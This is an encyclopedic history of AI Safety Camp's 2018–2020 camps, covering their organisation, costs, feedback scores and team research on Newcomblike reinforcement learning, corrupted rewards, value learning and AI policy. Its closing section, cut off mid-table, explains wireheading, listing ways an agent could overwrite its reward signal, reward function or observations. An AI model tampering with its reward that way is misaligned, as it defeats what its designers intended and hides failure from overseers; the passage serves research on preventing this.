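# AI Safety Camp's in-person camps, 2018 to 2020: Gran Canaria, Prague, Madrid and the Toronto camp that moved online

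## How the camp began: Gran Canaria, April 2018

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a volunteer-founded programme in which small teams of newcomers try out AI safety research. Its first three editions were residential camps in Las Palmas on Gran Canaria in April 2018 (AISC1), in Loutí near Prague in October 2018 (AISC2) and in the Madrid area in April and May 2019 (AISC3). The organisers planned a fourth (AISC4) for Toronto in May 2020 but ran it online because of COVID-19. "The camp in Spain" can mean either AISC1 or AISC3.

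AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, including systems far more capable than those in use. Much of it is called AI alignment, which Christiano defined in *AI alignment topics* as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". The field was small when the camp began. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) still called the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) an emerging field, and covered its problems, design ideas and policy in about twenty pages.

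A field of that size has few people who can train others. *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), the proposal the camp's organisers published that February, calls this shortage the bottleneck. The organisers hoped participants might go on to places such as DeepMind in London, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford or the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, but those groups could take few people, and formal funding was also scarce. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, chose seven machine-learning researchers from more than 180 applicants for its 2018 PhD fellowships. Someone from another discipline who lived far from these groups could read the papers online but had nobody to work with. Linda Linsefors was roughly in this position in 2017. She had a PhD in theoretical physics from Grenoble, had studied AI safety online for about a year, and worked at a laboratory in Umeå,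 Sweden.

The camp was meant as an "on-ramp" for such people. They would do concrete research in teams, aim for a publishable paper, and consult experts only at the few points where expert help was most useful. The organisers did not want the camp to also persuade outsiders that AI safety mattered, because they thought the two aims would mix badly. Unlike a summer school, the camp had no teachers, and participants were expected to fill the gaps in each other's knowledge.

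### From a conference corridor to a hostel

Linsefors discussed her problem at Effective Altruism Global London in November 2017, a conference of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. According to *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (Linsefors and a co-author, 2018), she was looking for researchers to work with and wanted a solution that would also help others in her situation. After many conversations, she had a vague plan to rent a venue somewhere and invite people to try doing research together.

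Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student at Imperial College London, overheard Linsefors, the camp's initiator, describing the idea at an open office hour. Later, while couchsurfing, she met Remmelt Ellen, the operations manager of Effective Altruism Netherlands, and they set up a Facebook group and a form for registering interest. Nandi Schoots, a data scientist with a master's in pure mathematics, and David Kristoffersson, a former project manager at Ericsson, found the group and joined the first call. The core team formed within a week. McGrath led team preparation, Ellen led meetings and logistics, Schoots led interviews and the programme, and Kristoffersson was "international connector". AI Safety Camp's later statistics also list Anne Wissemann as an organiser. She supported participants on site and oversaw supplies.

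The organisers first planned a single camp for July 2018, in Berlin or the UK. Then Maia Pasek, who died before the camp started, suggested Las Palmas. The island was cheap and attractive, and people there could arrange a venue (Karol Kubicki did most of this). The organisers decided to test the format there with a small pilot in April, and Greg Colbourn made a cancellable booking of an apartment for twelve. The full two-week camp, preceded by months of online work, would follow in the summer.

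The organisers changed this plan after 32 people applied in February, by Linsefors's count, most of them strong candidates. They booked an entire hostel and ran the full camp at once instead of turning most applicants away to keep the pilot small. This gave them three months less to plan. Applications closed on 12 February and the camp opened on 12 April. The teams needed about six weeks to prepare, which left about two and a half weeks to interview everyone, settle the topics and form the teams.

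### The format

Schoots and Markus Salmela helped the organisers interview the applicants. Linsefors reports that they accepted 25 of the 32 applicants and that four of those could not come, leaving 21. AI Safety Camp later reported 31 applicants, 27 accepted and 20 attending. The organisers therefore accepted 78% or 87% of applicants, depending on the count, on the condition that each found a team.

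Participants then wrote down topics they wanted to work on in four broad areas: agent foundations (the theory of what a rational agent is), machine-learning safety, policy and strategy, and human values. Over a series of calls, they sorted themselves into five teams around the most popular ideas. The proposal had advised them to choose questions that a team could answer quickly and divide among its members, ideally from the "future work" section of a recent paper. It acknowledged that this would favour incremental research, but justified the approach by the aim of producing new researchers, who could take bigger risks later.

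The preparation phase consisted of about six weeks of part-time work online. The teams read up on their subjects so that they would not have to spend the camp studying papers. Each team decided how to use the time. Some divided the reading among their members, and others wrote research proposals and sent them to senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans.

The camp itself ran from 12 to 22 April. It opened with a ceremony on day one. The teams worked on days two and three, then presented their research ideas on day four and took half the day off. Days five and six mixed research with support sessions, and day seven was free. The teams worked again on days eight to ten, with a careers session on day nine and final presentations on day ten. On day eleven everyone filled in a feedback form and left. The organisers saw the schedule as three arcs, each growing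 more intense and then easing, so that people could work hard without burning out.

Two of the support sessions were Hamming circles and "research ducking". A Hamming circle is an exercise from the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques. A few people take turns, and the whole group spends each turn on one member's most important problem. The exercise is named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they were not working on them. The camp's circles mixed members of different teams. Research ducking adapts a programmer's habit of explaining faulty code aloud to a rubber duck, which often exposes the fault. At the camp, one participant talked through a research problem while another listened.

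A few participants found these sessions surprisingly useful. But the sessions were held during the day and kept teams from their research, so the organisers advised later camps to make them optional and hold them in the evening. Participants also started their own activities, using the dining-room blackboard to announce yoga, hikes, dinners and a talk on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Wissemann and Ben Sancetta, both experienced mentors from Center for Applied Rationality workshops, were there to help with personal or team troubles and had only a handful of conversations.

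### Money and survey scores

The camp cost €11,572, or about €579 for each of 20 participants, somewhat more than Prague would cost and well below Madrid. The figure leaves out some things that the organisers paid for themselves, and the organisers were volunteers, so the real cost of putting on such an event was higher. Four donors made it possible:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lotta and Claes Linsefors | €4,000 |
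| Greg Colbourn | €3,430 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley | €3,223 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | €2,961 |

These gifts add up to €13,614, but AI Safety Camp later recorded receiving €13,705. Effective Altruism Netherlands held the money in its bank account and passed the remainder, a little over €2,100, to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism for the next camp.

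Twenty participants filled in the feedback form. On what appears to be a five-point scale, they gave the camp overall 4.75, their fellow participants 4.6 and the research sprint, the full-time work on site, 4.5. They gave lower scores to food (3.3), team formation (3.39), the preparation phase (3.59) and accommodation (3.7). People tend to be generous after ten days in good company, and the scores don't measure the quality of the research. The low scores are probably more informative than the high ones, and they match what the organisers thought had gone wrong.

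### What the teams worked on

One team studied bounded rationality, or how agents with limited knowledge and computing time make decisions. Linsefors also mentions an "irrationality team" of five, possibly the same team under another name, which split in two because one of its topics was too small for five people. Justin Shovelain told the organisers that about a quarter of the work behind a later essay on strategy came from the camp. The essay is about improving the future by influencing the benevolence, intelligence and power of those who shape it.

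Jessica Cooper, Kubicki, Gavin Leech and McGrath worked on side effects. An agent causes a side effect when it does avoidable damage while reaching its goal, like a robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it that the vase mattered. DeepMind had recently released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on a small board. Data Circles' *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2022) explains that the agent receives one score as its reward, while a second, hidden score measures whether it behaved safely. An agent can do well on the first and badly on the second, and researchers study the gap between them. The team wrote software and a blog post on preventing side effects in these environments, and offered their code to DeepMind's public repository. Their work closely resembled the imaginary project that the organisers had used to illustrate their proposal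 two months earlier. Leech later became a director of Arb, a research firm that the organisers commissioned to assess the camp's impact. Holton and Yagudin disclose the connection in that assessment.

### The Safe AF team and Newcomb's problem

The camp's best-known result came from Safe AF, a team made up of James Bell, Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The standard theory assumes that the environment reacts to the agent's actions. In their 2021 paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, they examined what happens when the environment also reacts to the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

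Their practical example is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers cannot tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both. Careful driving does better in this trial because it prevents accidents and makes trips only slightly longer. The makers then put thousands of cars on the road that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off, which makes trips much longer and removes part of the safety gain. The trial could not measure this effect because other drivers did not know when the car would be careful.

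Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has the same structure in a purer form. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you can take either the opaque box alone or both. Someone who can predict your policy has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected you to take only that one, and nothing if he expected you to take both. Some people argue for taking only the opaque box, because those who do so get the million. Others answer that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and that taking both gives you $1,000 more in either case.

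Bell and colleagues use smaller sums. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes one box. The predictor knows *p*, and fills the opaque box with probability *p*. One box then pays 10*p* on average and two boxes pay 5 + 10*p*. The average over all the agent's choices is

*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*.

This rises with *p*, so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10 a round. Always taking two earns 5. But at any fixed *p*, the rounds with two boxes pay exactly 5 more than the rounds with one:

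| Chance of taking one box (*p*) | Average from one box | Average from two boxes | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

Suppose a learner starts at *p* = 0.5 and plays 1,000 rounds. In about 500 of them it takes one box, finds 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, and averages 5. In the other 500 it takes both boxes, gets 15 half the time and 5 otherwise, and averages 10. A value-based learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and shifts towards the action with the higher estimate, so it takes two boxes more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often. At *p* = 0.1 both averages have dropped by 4, and taking two boxes still averages 5 more than taking one. The learner therefore keeps shifting towards two boxes while its average reward falls from 7.5 towards 5. Its estimates are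 correct at every stage, but they don't account for the policy's effect on how often the box contains money.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be strongly ratifiable. The term "ratifiable" comes from philosophical decision theory, and a policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is always to take both boxes. The proof requires that the learner choose the actions with the highest estimates in the long run, and that its estimates become accurate for the policy on which it settles. Common algorithms such as Q-learning meet the second condition if they keep trying every action occasionally and adjust their estimates at a suitable rate. A learner that stops experimenting can keep taking one box forever because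 it never finds out what two boxes would pay.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, another old puzzle, you must choose between two cities, and Death, who can predict your policy, goes to the one where he expects you. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value cannot do this, so it never converges. Bell and colleagues also ran a lopsided version of the puzzle, in which the best policy is to go to one city two times in three. Learners that chose more randomly at first and became decisive slowly enough reliably found that policy over many thousands of runs. So value-based learning can work when the environment responds to the policy, because the ratifiable policy is sometimes also the best one.

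How much the Newcomb result proves depends on what the predictor predicts. In the more common telling, he predicts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot evade him by randomising. The authors point out in a footnote that this version is an ordinary learning problem. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, taking one box yields 9 on average and taking two yields 6, so the same learner would learn to take one. They think their own version is more realistic for AI, since a program can act more or less at random while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. They also concede that their examples are exaggerated, since most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond only to what the car does.

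According to AI Safety Camp's list of outputs, work on the paper began at the camp in early 2018, and the paper first appeared in December 2020 and won a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS 2021, a major machine-learning conference. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on its argument for judging whole policies and describes a working agent of that kind for Newcomb-like problems. Two of the team, Oesterheld and Skalse, continued to publish in the field. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, described a different sort of learner that does come to take one box. Skalse co-led *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which set out a programme for AI systems with provable safety guarantees.

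### Two criteria for success

The organisers had committed to two tests in their proposal. Within six months of the camp, there should be at least three draft papers that the research community considered promising. Within a year, at least three participants should have funding or a research role in AI safety or strategy. The organisers wrote both tests for the summer camp and applied them to Gran Canaria when the pilot grew.

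In June 2018 Linsefors called passing the first test "plausible", with one paper in preparation. AI Safety Camp lists one paper, one piece of software and one blog post from AISC1. The list depends on people sending in their work, so it may be incomplete, but on this evidence the camp did not pass the first test. The paper came out more than two years after the deadline. Six months was perhaps unrealistic for people doing their first research in a new field, most of whom went home to other work after ten days.

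The second test went better, and Linsefors reported that participants had met it less than a month after the camp. The bounded rationality team had won money from Paul Christiano to continue. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) had announced about $120,000 for independent work at $10,000 a month, and the team's grant probably came from this. In August, CHAI (2018) listed Linsefors among the MIRI participants at a workshop for research interns. At least two participants changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more said they felt more motivated or more confident about research. It is hard to know how much of this the camp caused, because many participants were already junior researchers or had already decided on the field, and some would surely have found funding anyway.

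### What the organisers learned

The organisers collected their lessons in a 14-page internal document and published the main ones. Several came from rushing, as they had put out documents in a hurry and spent too little time comparing venues. The participants' marks for food and accommodation suggest that the hurried preparation affected them too.

Forming teams was the harder problem, because the steps had no obvious order. Organisers can accept people and build teams around them, or form teams first and admit whoever fits. They can choose the topics before forming teams or let the teams choose. At Gran Canaria the organisers tried to do everything at once, and applicants who had passed the interview still did not know whether they had a place. After the team of five split, they recommended limiting teams to four people.

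The camp's design relied on making good use of a little expert time, but senior researchers were slow to reply when the organisers asked them to advise. If the organisers waited until the teams had chosen their topics, the replies might come too late to be useful, but if they wrote earlier, they would be asking many busy people whose specialities turned out not to match. The organisers had no time to work out a strategy, so the teams had to approach advisors themselves.

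Most of the organisers were also exhausted afterwards and had no intention of leading another camp soon. Ellen and Linsefors did return, and in late 2024 *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* still described Ellen as coordinating projects and Linsefors as moving from organiser to advisor. Several of the Gran Canaria participants took over for the second camp, in Prague that October.

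## The Prague camp, October 2018

Most of the second camp's organisers were new. Anne Wissemann stayed on from Gran Canaria and was joined by Johannes Heidecke, Jan Kulveit, Jiří Nádvorník, Kristina Němcová and Jessica Cooper, who had been a participant at the first camp. Remmelt Ellen advised them, and the group worked with the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. Prague had an active community to draw on. *HLAI 2018 Field Report*, a visitor's account of an AI conference there, describes the city as "rapidly becoming a hub for effective altruists in Europe".

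The association also organised the Human-aligned AI Summer School, held in Prague that August. The two events are easy to confuse because many of the same people organised and attended both. The summer school had university backing and followed the usual academic format of talks and coffee breaks, with little time for independent research. At the camp, which had no university backing, participants spent most of their time on their own projects.

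The camp was free to attend. A reader of the announcement asked who was paying, and objected when told that effective altruist donors would. The reader thought they should fund a research camp only if evidence showed that it would achieve more than ordinary academic research, and said that European public funders already supported talented young researchers. Ellen replied that public grants would take much longer to get, that their administrators would need a long explanation of why AI alignment mattered, and that a camp outside academia would have little credibility with them. Another supporter added that Open Philanthropy was too big to spend time on projects this small. Nobody could settle the argument with evidence, because the only previous camp had ended a few months earlier.

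### Ten days at Loutí

The camp ran from 4 to 14 October at a rural centre in Loutí, which AI Safety Camp used again in 2022. AI Safety Camp recorded 57 applicants, 26 more than for Gran Canaria. The organisers interviewed 44 people and accepted 37, and 27 of those came. The camp had ten teams, twice as many as the first camp, so the average team on site had fewer than three members.

The camp cost €14,762, which was €43 under budget and came to about €547 per person. The organisers raised €13,834 and had another €2,129 from the first camp, so they had a little over €1,200 left.

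The Prague camp kept the basic format, with about seven weeks of online preparation followed by the research sprint. Besides research, the camp included hikes, a puzzle hunt, one-to-one conversations, workshops and a "research night" for people who liked to work late.

Twenty-one of the 27 participants filled in AI Safety Camp's feedback form. The table compares their average scores, out of 5, with those from Gran Canaria.

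| | Gran Canaria | Prague |
|---|---|---|
| Camp overall | 4.75 | 4.76 |
| Research sprint | 4.5 | 4.48 |
| Location | 4.5 | 4.86 |
| Accommodation | 3.7 | 4.67 |
| Food | 3.3 | 4.62 |
| Application process | 3.85 | 4.57 |
| Team formation | 3.39 | 3.95 |
| Preparation phase | 3.59 | 3.33 |
| Topic generation | 4.17 | 3.19 |

The new organisers had solved the problems with food and lodging. Eighteen of the 21 gave the location full marks, and most of the remaining complaints were about flies, pillows and overheated bedrooms. One participant praised Němcová as an "ops-monster". Participants gave an average of 4.71 when asked how likely they were to recommend the camp to a friend.

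Topic generation, the stage at which participants proposed and chose research questions, scored almost a full point lower than at Gran Canaria. Small differences mean little with about twenty replies from each camp, but this drop was large. Opinion was also divided, with seven people giving it 1 or 2 and nine giving it 4 or 5.

### Why the preparation disappointed

The most detailed complaint was that many topics were interesting areas with no specific question to answer. A team that starts from "value learning", for example, can't tell which papers it can skip or when it has finished. The participant who made this complaint had avoided several teams because their direction was unclear, and wanted every proposal to include a concise research question before anyone chose a team. Someone else asked that proposals meet a higher standard of depth and concreteness before the vote.

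The way people were matched to topics made this worse. One participant ended up on a team whose members had little in common except that their preferences had not fitted anyone else's. Another advised against forming teams around topics that no member had proposed. Calls sometimes came at short notice, and information was spread across emails, Slack messages and documents.

Few teams worked hard between forming and October. Ten of the 21 found the preparation too light and two found it too intense. Participants suggested small compulsory deliverables, regular calls and a check-in every two weeks. Several said it was hard to do mathematics or keep a team together over the internet, especially when people were travelling or moving house. Deadlines would probably have helped and taken the organisers little effort, but one person liked being independent and another doubted that more involvement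 would be worth the organisers' time.

Access to senior researchers was uneven. One team got detailed feedback from three advisors. A member of another team had expected more senior support after the interview than they got. A participant working on AI strategy said advisors in that field were especially hard to find. The Gran Canaria organisers had had much the same problem.

Some teams also lost members. On one team, one person never arrived and another lost interest in the topic. Another participant worked closely with one teammate after they "effectively lost half our team", and one had to share a bedroom with a person who had abandoned their project. Such losses hurt a team of three badly. When the form asked for the ideal team size, 14 people chose four, five chose three and one chose three and a half. One of the 14 argued for four because somebody would probably drop out.

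Participants disagreed about whether ten days was too long. Of the 17 who said whether they had experienced diminishing returns, eight reported a decline, starting anywhere from the second day to the last few days. Seven noticed little or no decline, and some of these worked better every day. The other two slumped in the middle and recovered. The work itself may explain part of the difference. One person thought that being in the same place was vital for agreeing on a direction but mattered less for the work that followed, except perhaps in programming. Another was very productive until the first presentation and then felt the job was done.

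### The projects

AI Safety Camp lists outputs from eight of the ten Prague teams: two papers, three pieces of software and four blog posts or online documents. Most of the projects were about how an AI system could learn or pursue the right goals.

Vegard Blindheim, Anton Osika and Roland Pihlakas wrote about corrigibility, meaning an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. They proposed giving an agent several goals that it must satisfy together, with diminishing returns on each, so that it gains little by pushing one to an extreme. Zera Alexander, Andrew Schreiber and Fabian Steuer built software to show what a reinforcement learning agent responds to in its surroundings. They reached the final round for an Effective Altruism Grant but did not get the money. Stanislav Böhm, Tomáš Gavenčiak, Torben Swoboda and Mikhail Yagudin studied how to infer players' values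 from games.

Kulveit, Linda Linsefors and Alexey Turchin examined hidden assumptions about human values. Kulveit later published a post on the subject, but according to the list, little of it probably came from the camp, where he was busy with other things. He went on to a research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute and then to lead the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, according to the staff page of PAIR, a camp he directed in 2023 and 2024. He was already organising events in the field in 2018, so his career is poor evidence of how the camp affected newcomers.

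### When the reward signal is wrong

Jason Mancuso, Tomasz Kisielewski, David Lindner and Alok Singh produced the most technical result, published as *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019). A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. An agent moves between states, and its current state and action determine the chances of what happens next. Normally the agent also sees the reward it earns. The team studied the case in which the reward shown in some states is wrong.

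A state's reward is corrupt if the agent observes one value but actually receives another, perhaps because of a broken sensor or a software bug. Ordinary learning algorithms do badly here because they seek the highest observed reward, and a state with a greatly overstated reward looks exactly like a very good one. Revisiting the state doesn't help if it shows the same wrong value every time.

The agent therefore needs some other reason to distrust a reading. Mancuso and his colleagues assume that true rewards change gradually. They use a distance *d* between states, and require that for any two states *s* and *t* the true rewards *R* satisfy

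|*R*(*s*) − *R*(*t*)| ≤ *d*(*s*, *t*).

On a board where distance is measured in steps, the true rewards of two cells can differ by at most the number of steps between them. Two observed rewards that differ by more than that are in conflict, and at least one of them must be false. Corruption is "spiky" when false rewards differ so much from nearby rewards that every corrupt state has more conflicts than any uncorrupted one.

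In the paper's own illustration, a corner cell with a true reward of 6 shows 11, and the cell next to it shows 7. A single row of five cells is enough to see how the method works:

| Cell | True reward | Observed reward | Conflicts with other cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (corner) | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

An ordinary learner goes to the corner and stays there, appearing to earn 11 a step but actually earning 6. It would have earned 7 in the next cell. The detection algorithm counts conflicts, meaning pairs of cells whose observed rewards differ by more than the limit. The corner's reward differs from cell 2's by 4, when the limit is 1, and from cell 3's by 5, when the limit is 2. The corner also conflicts with cells 4 and 5, while the other cells conflict only with the corner. The algorithm labels states as corrupt, starting with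 those that have the most conflicts, until no conflicts remain, so here it labels only the corner.

The cells with accurate rewards also limit what the corner's true reward can be. The corner is one step from a cell with a reward of 7, so its true reward must be between 6 and 8. The agent doesn't have the exact value, but it can ignore the 11, which is outside that range.

The team proved that agents can solve sufficiently spiky environments and derived a bound on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. Their detection method works alongside any common reinforcement learning algorithm. In tests on two small gridworlds, the method found the corrupt states and the agent learned the best policy despite them.

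The algorithm can detect an error only if it breaks the assumption that true rewards change gradually. If the corner showed 8 instead of 11, it would differ from cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 by 1, 2, 3 and 4, all within the limits. The algorithm would find nothing wrong, and the learner would still choose the corner and lose one point a step. A small error can therefore do as much harm as a large one. Someone also has to choose a distance measure for which true rewards change gradually, which is easy on a board but much harder for a household robot. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 4,950 pairs on a board of 100 cells to about 500 billion in an environment with a million states.

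Mancuso and his colleagues presented the paper at the AI safety workshop of IJCAI 2019, a large AI conference, and thanked the camp in it. Later researchers have taken other approaches to corrupted rewards. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) deals with an adversary who tampers with a small fraction of the rewards, and its algorithm uses past rewards to limit the damage. The Prague team's method is instead meant for states whose reward is wrong every time.

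### Learning what people want

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a reward from human behaviour instead of having its designers specify one. For instance, a program might watch an expert driver and work out which goals would explain the driving. Garriga-Alonso, Osika and colleagues built *irl-benchmark*, a software library for comparing such methods. It had four algorithms and two versions of FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent must cross ice without falling into holes.

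They built it because results in the field were hard to reproduce. Researchers often did not release the expert demonstrations their programs had learned from, and *IRL Benchmark*, the library's documentation, says that "no one is really sure what the state of the art currently is". The library let researchers swap in a new environment, algorithm or measure of success while keeping everything else the same. It was a reasonable project for a short camp, since even a partial version was usable. Parts of it stayed unfinished; for example, the metrics section on the project's front page is empty.

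Another Prague team worked on a deeper problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which is that people often do things they would rather not do. If a program observes a dieter eating sweets, it may infer that the dieter wants as much sugar as possible. *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning* (Nandi, 2018), posted in November, separates three meanings of "preference". Liking is the pleasure a person feels, wanting is the urge that makes them act, and approving is their considered judgement of what they should do. Any of the three can occur without the others. Some addicts want a drug that they neither like nor approve of, and many people like and approve of a hobby but can't get themselves to start.

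The team proposed measuring liking from facial expressions, wanting from behaviour and approval from what people say, and turning each into a numerical reward. An AI system would then have to combine the three, and the result depends heavily on how it does so. In the team's example, Bob is on a diet and may see sugar and eat it, see it and resist, or never see it. One rule penalises the square of each score's distance from 100, and under it the best outcome is that Bob eats the sugar. A more cautious rule compares outcomes first by the lowest of their three scores, and under it the best outcome is that he never sees the sugar.

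One reader of the post objected that the formula for combining the scores might have to be so complicated that the three-way division would no longer be useful. The post doesn't really answer this. It suggests choosing the formula case by case, perhaps by asking people how they want their own conflicts settled, and leaves collecting the data to future research. Its more modest suggestion is more convincing. When the three measures disagree, the system can treat this as a warning that one of them may be misleading and ask the person before acting.

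### How a policy becomes law

Only one of the listed projects was about government. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) pointed out that researchers were proposing many policies to reduce the risks of AI but seldom asking how a government would adopt or carry them out. They called for a new field of research on that question. A proposal can fail to get attention, change beyond recognition in the legislature, or become law and have unintended effects.

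They follow a policy through five stages: getting a problem onto the agenda, formulating a response, adopting it, implementing it and evaluating the results. At each stage they ask what existing political science would mean for AI. Basic income and safety standards might both reduce AI risk, for example, but they would meet different opposition. Basic income moves money between social classes and would probably divide the whole country, whereas regulators, experts and companies would fight over safety standards largely out of public view.

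In the theory Perry and Uuk use for the early stages, a proposal can advance only when public concern, a workable solution and a favourable political mood coincide. Such windows are rare and can close for years, as happened with American healthcare after Bill Clinton's reform failed. If some dangers of AI require action by the state, there will be few chances to act.

The paper is better at raising questions than answering them, and ends with a long list of them. Perry and Uuk acknowledge that scholars have heavily criticised the division into stages, partly because it does not explain what moves a policy from one to the next. They also leave out international agreements, a serious gap for a technology that several countries are developing. Still, they published in a journal seven months after the camp and thanked its organisers and participants for their comments. Perry then organised the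 next camp, near Madrid, with Lindner, Steuer and Gavenčiak, who were all from other Prague teams.

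## The camp near Madrid in 2019 and the programme that split off

In June 2018 the Gran Canaria organisers announced a third camp for around March 2019 in Blackpool, England. They planned to use the EA Hotel, which offered researchers free accommodation. The camp instead took place in Spain from 26 April to 5 May 2019, and the organisers do not seem to have published a reason for the move. The hotel still hosted similar events. *Two AI Safety events at EA Hotel in August*, a 2019 announcement, invited beginners to a workshop and more experienced people to an unconference, a meeting whose attendees set the programme.

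The exact location in Spain is also uncertain. AI Safety Camp gives it as Madrid. The organisers wrote "near Madrid" in their grant application, quoted in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), and one team thanked the organisers of the camp "in Avila, Spain". Ávila is both a city roughly 100 km north-west of Madrid and the province around it, so the camp was probably somewhere in that area. None of these sources names the venue or a local host.

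Besides Perry, Lindner, Steuer and Gavenčiak, the organisers were Remmelt Ellen, Kristina Němcová, Sabrina Kavanagh and Johannes Heidecke. Heidecke had been the main organiser in Prague and now advised the core team and raised money. The organisers received 69 applications, 12 more than for Prague, interviewed 45 people and accepted 40. Seven of the 40 were organisers, five of whom had been participants before. Twenty-eight people came and worked in nine teams. If all seven organisers came, they made up a quarter of the camp.

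The camp cost about €20,986, or €750 per person, compared with €547 in Prague. The organisers had budgeted €18,900, but that left out their own compensation and a follow-up camp, so it is hard to tell whether they overspent. They received €21,980, close to the value of $25,000 that spring, so a single $25,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an effective altruism grant-maker, probably paid for the whole camp. The remaining €994 stayed in the Czech association's account.

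### Better preparation, lower marks for the camp

Twenty-five people filled in the feedback form, possibly including some of the organisers. Their average scores, out of 5, compare with Prague's as follows:

| | Prague | Madrid area |
|---|---|---|
| Topic generation | 3.19 | 3.92 |
| Preparation phase | 3.33 | 3.85 |
| Team formation | 3.95 | 4.27 |
| Well informed | 4.42 | 4.62 |
| Application process | 4.57 | 4.35 |
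| Research sprint | 4.48 | 4.23 |
| Own team | 4.43 | 4.12 |
| Other participants | 4.43 | 4.27 |
| Camp overall | 4.76 | 4.46 |

Scores for topic generation and preparation, the weakest parts of the Prague camp, both rose by half a point or more. The score for the ten days on site fell by 0.3 to 4.46. That is still high, and the drop is weak evidence with so few replies, but the organisers also thought less of this camp, which AI Safety Camp later described as "probably our least well-organised edition". The organisers had also talked to participants who seemed more advanced, such as people who had published with a researcher at an AI safety organisation, and heard mixed opinions. One experienced researcher and organiser roughly concluded that the camp was "on the edge of fundable".

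It is not clear what went wrong. The published figures for this camp include no scores for food, accommodation or location, so they can't show whether the trouble was practical. The organisers may have had too much to do, since at least two of them, Lindner and Steuer, were also on research teams.

### The projects

AI Safety Camp lists outputs from four of the nine teams, compared with eight of the ten in Prague. Jonas Müller, Miles Tidmarsh and Vasily Kuznetsov wrote software that implements their mathematical model of cooperation. Vojta Kovarik, Anna Gajdova, Lindner, Lukas Finnveden and Rajashree Agrawal wrote a blog post on AI safety debate and its applications. Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI on questions that people can't easily answer. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges between them. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw when the other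 AI points it out, even if they could not have found it alone.

Dmitry Nikulin, Sebastian Kosch, Steuer and Hoagy Cunningham worked on attention in reinforcement learning. Attention lets a neural network give some parts of its input more weight than others. Researchers can display these weights over a game screen, for example, to get an idea of which parts affect an agent's choices. Steuer had worked on a similar question in Prague.

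The fourth team wrote the camp's only listed paper, *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019). It is about agents that can falsify the reward themselves, whereas Mancuso and his colleagues in Prague had studied agents that see a false reward because something is broken.

### Six ways to wirehead

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in the 1950s. In them, rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food, according to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025). Majha and colleagues define wireheading as an AI system corrupting its own internal structure to get the highest reward without achieving what its designer wanted.

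Traditional theories of rational action don't allow for this. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that these theories treat the agent as separate from its environment and acting on it from outside. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives a program of length *l* bits a weight of 2^(−*l*), so each extra bit halves the weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It can't alter its own workings, because they are not part of the world it acts on. A real program runs on a computer that is part of the world, so its actions might affect its own memory.

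A theory of fully embedded agents has proved very hard to work out. Majha and colleagues therefore started from AIXI and moved its parts into the environment a few at a time. They drew the result as a diagram in which arrows show what affects what: the state of the world affects the agent's observation, the observation affects its belief, and the reward function calculates a reward from one of these. The agent's action is meant to change only the state of the world. Every other part that it can reach is an opportunity to wirehead:

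| Part the agent changes | How a cleaning robot could do it | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Write the highest possible number where the reward is stored | Always |
| Reward function | Change the rule so that every room earns full marks | Always |
| Observation | Replace what the camera shows with a clean room | If reward depends on observations |
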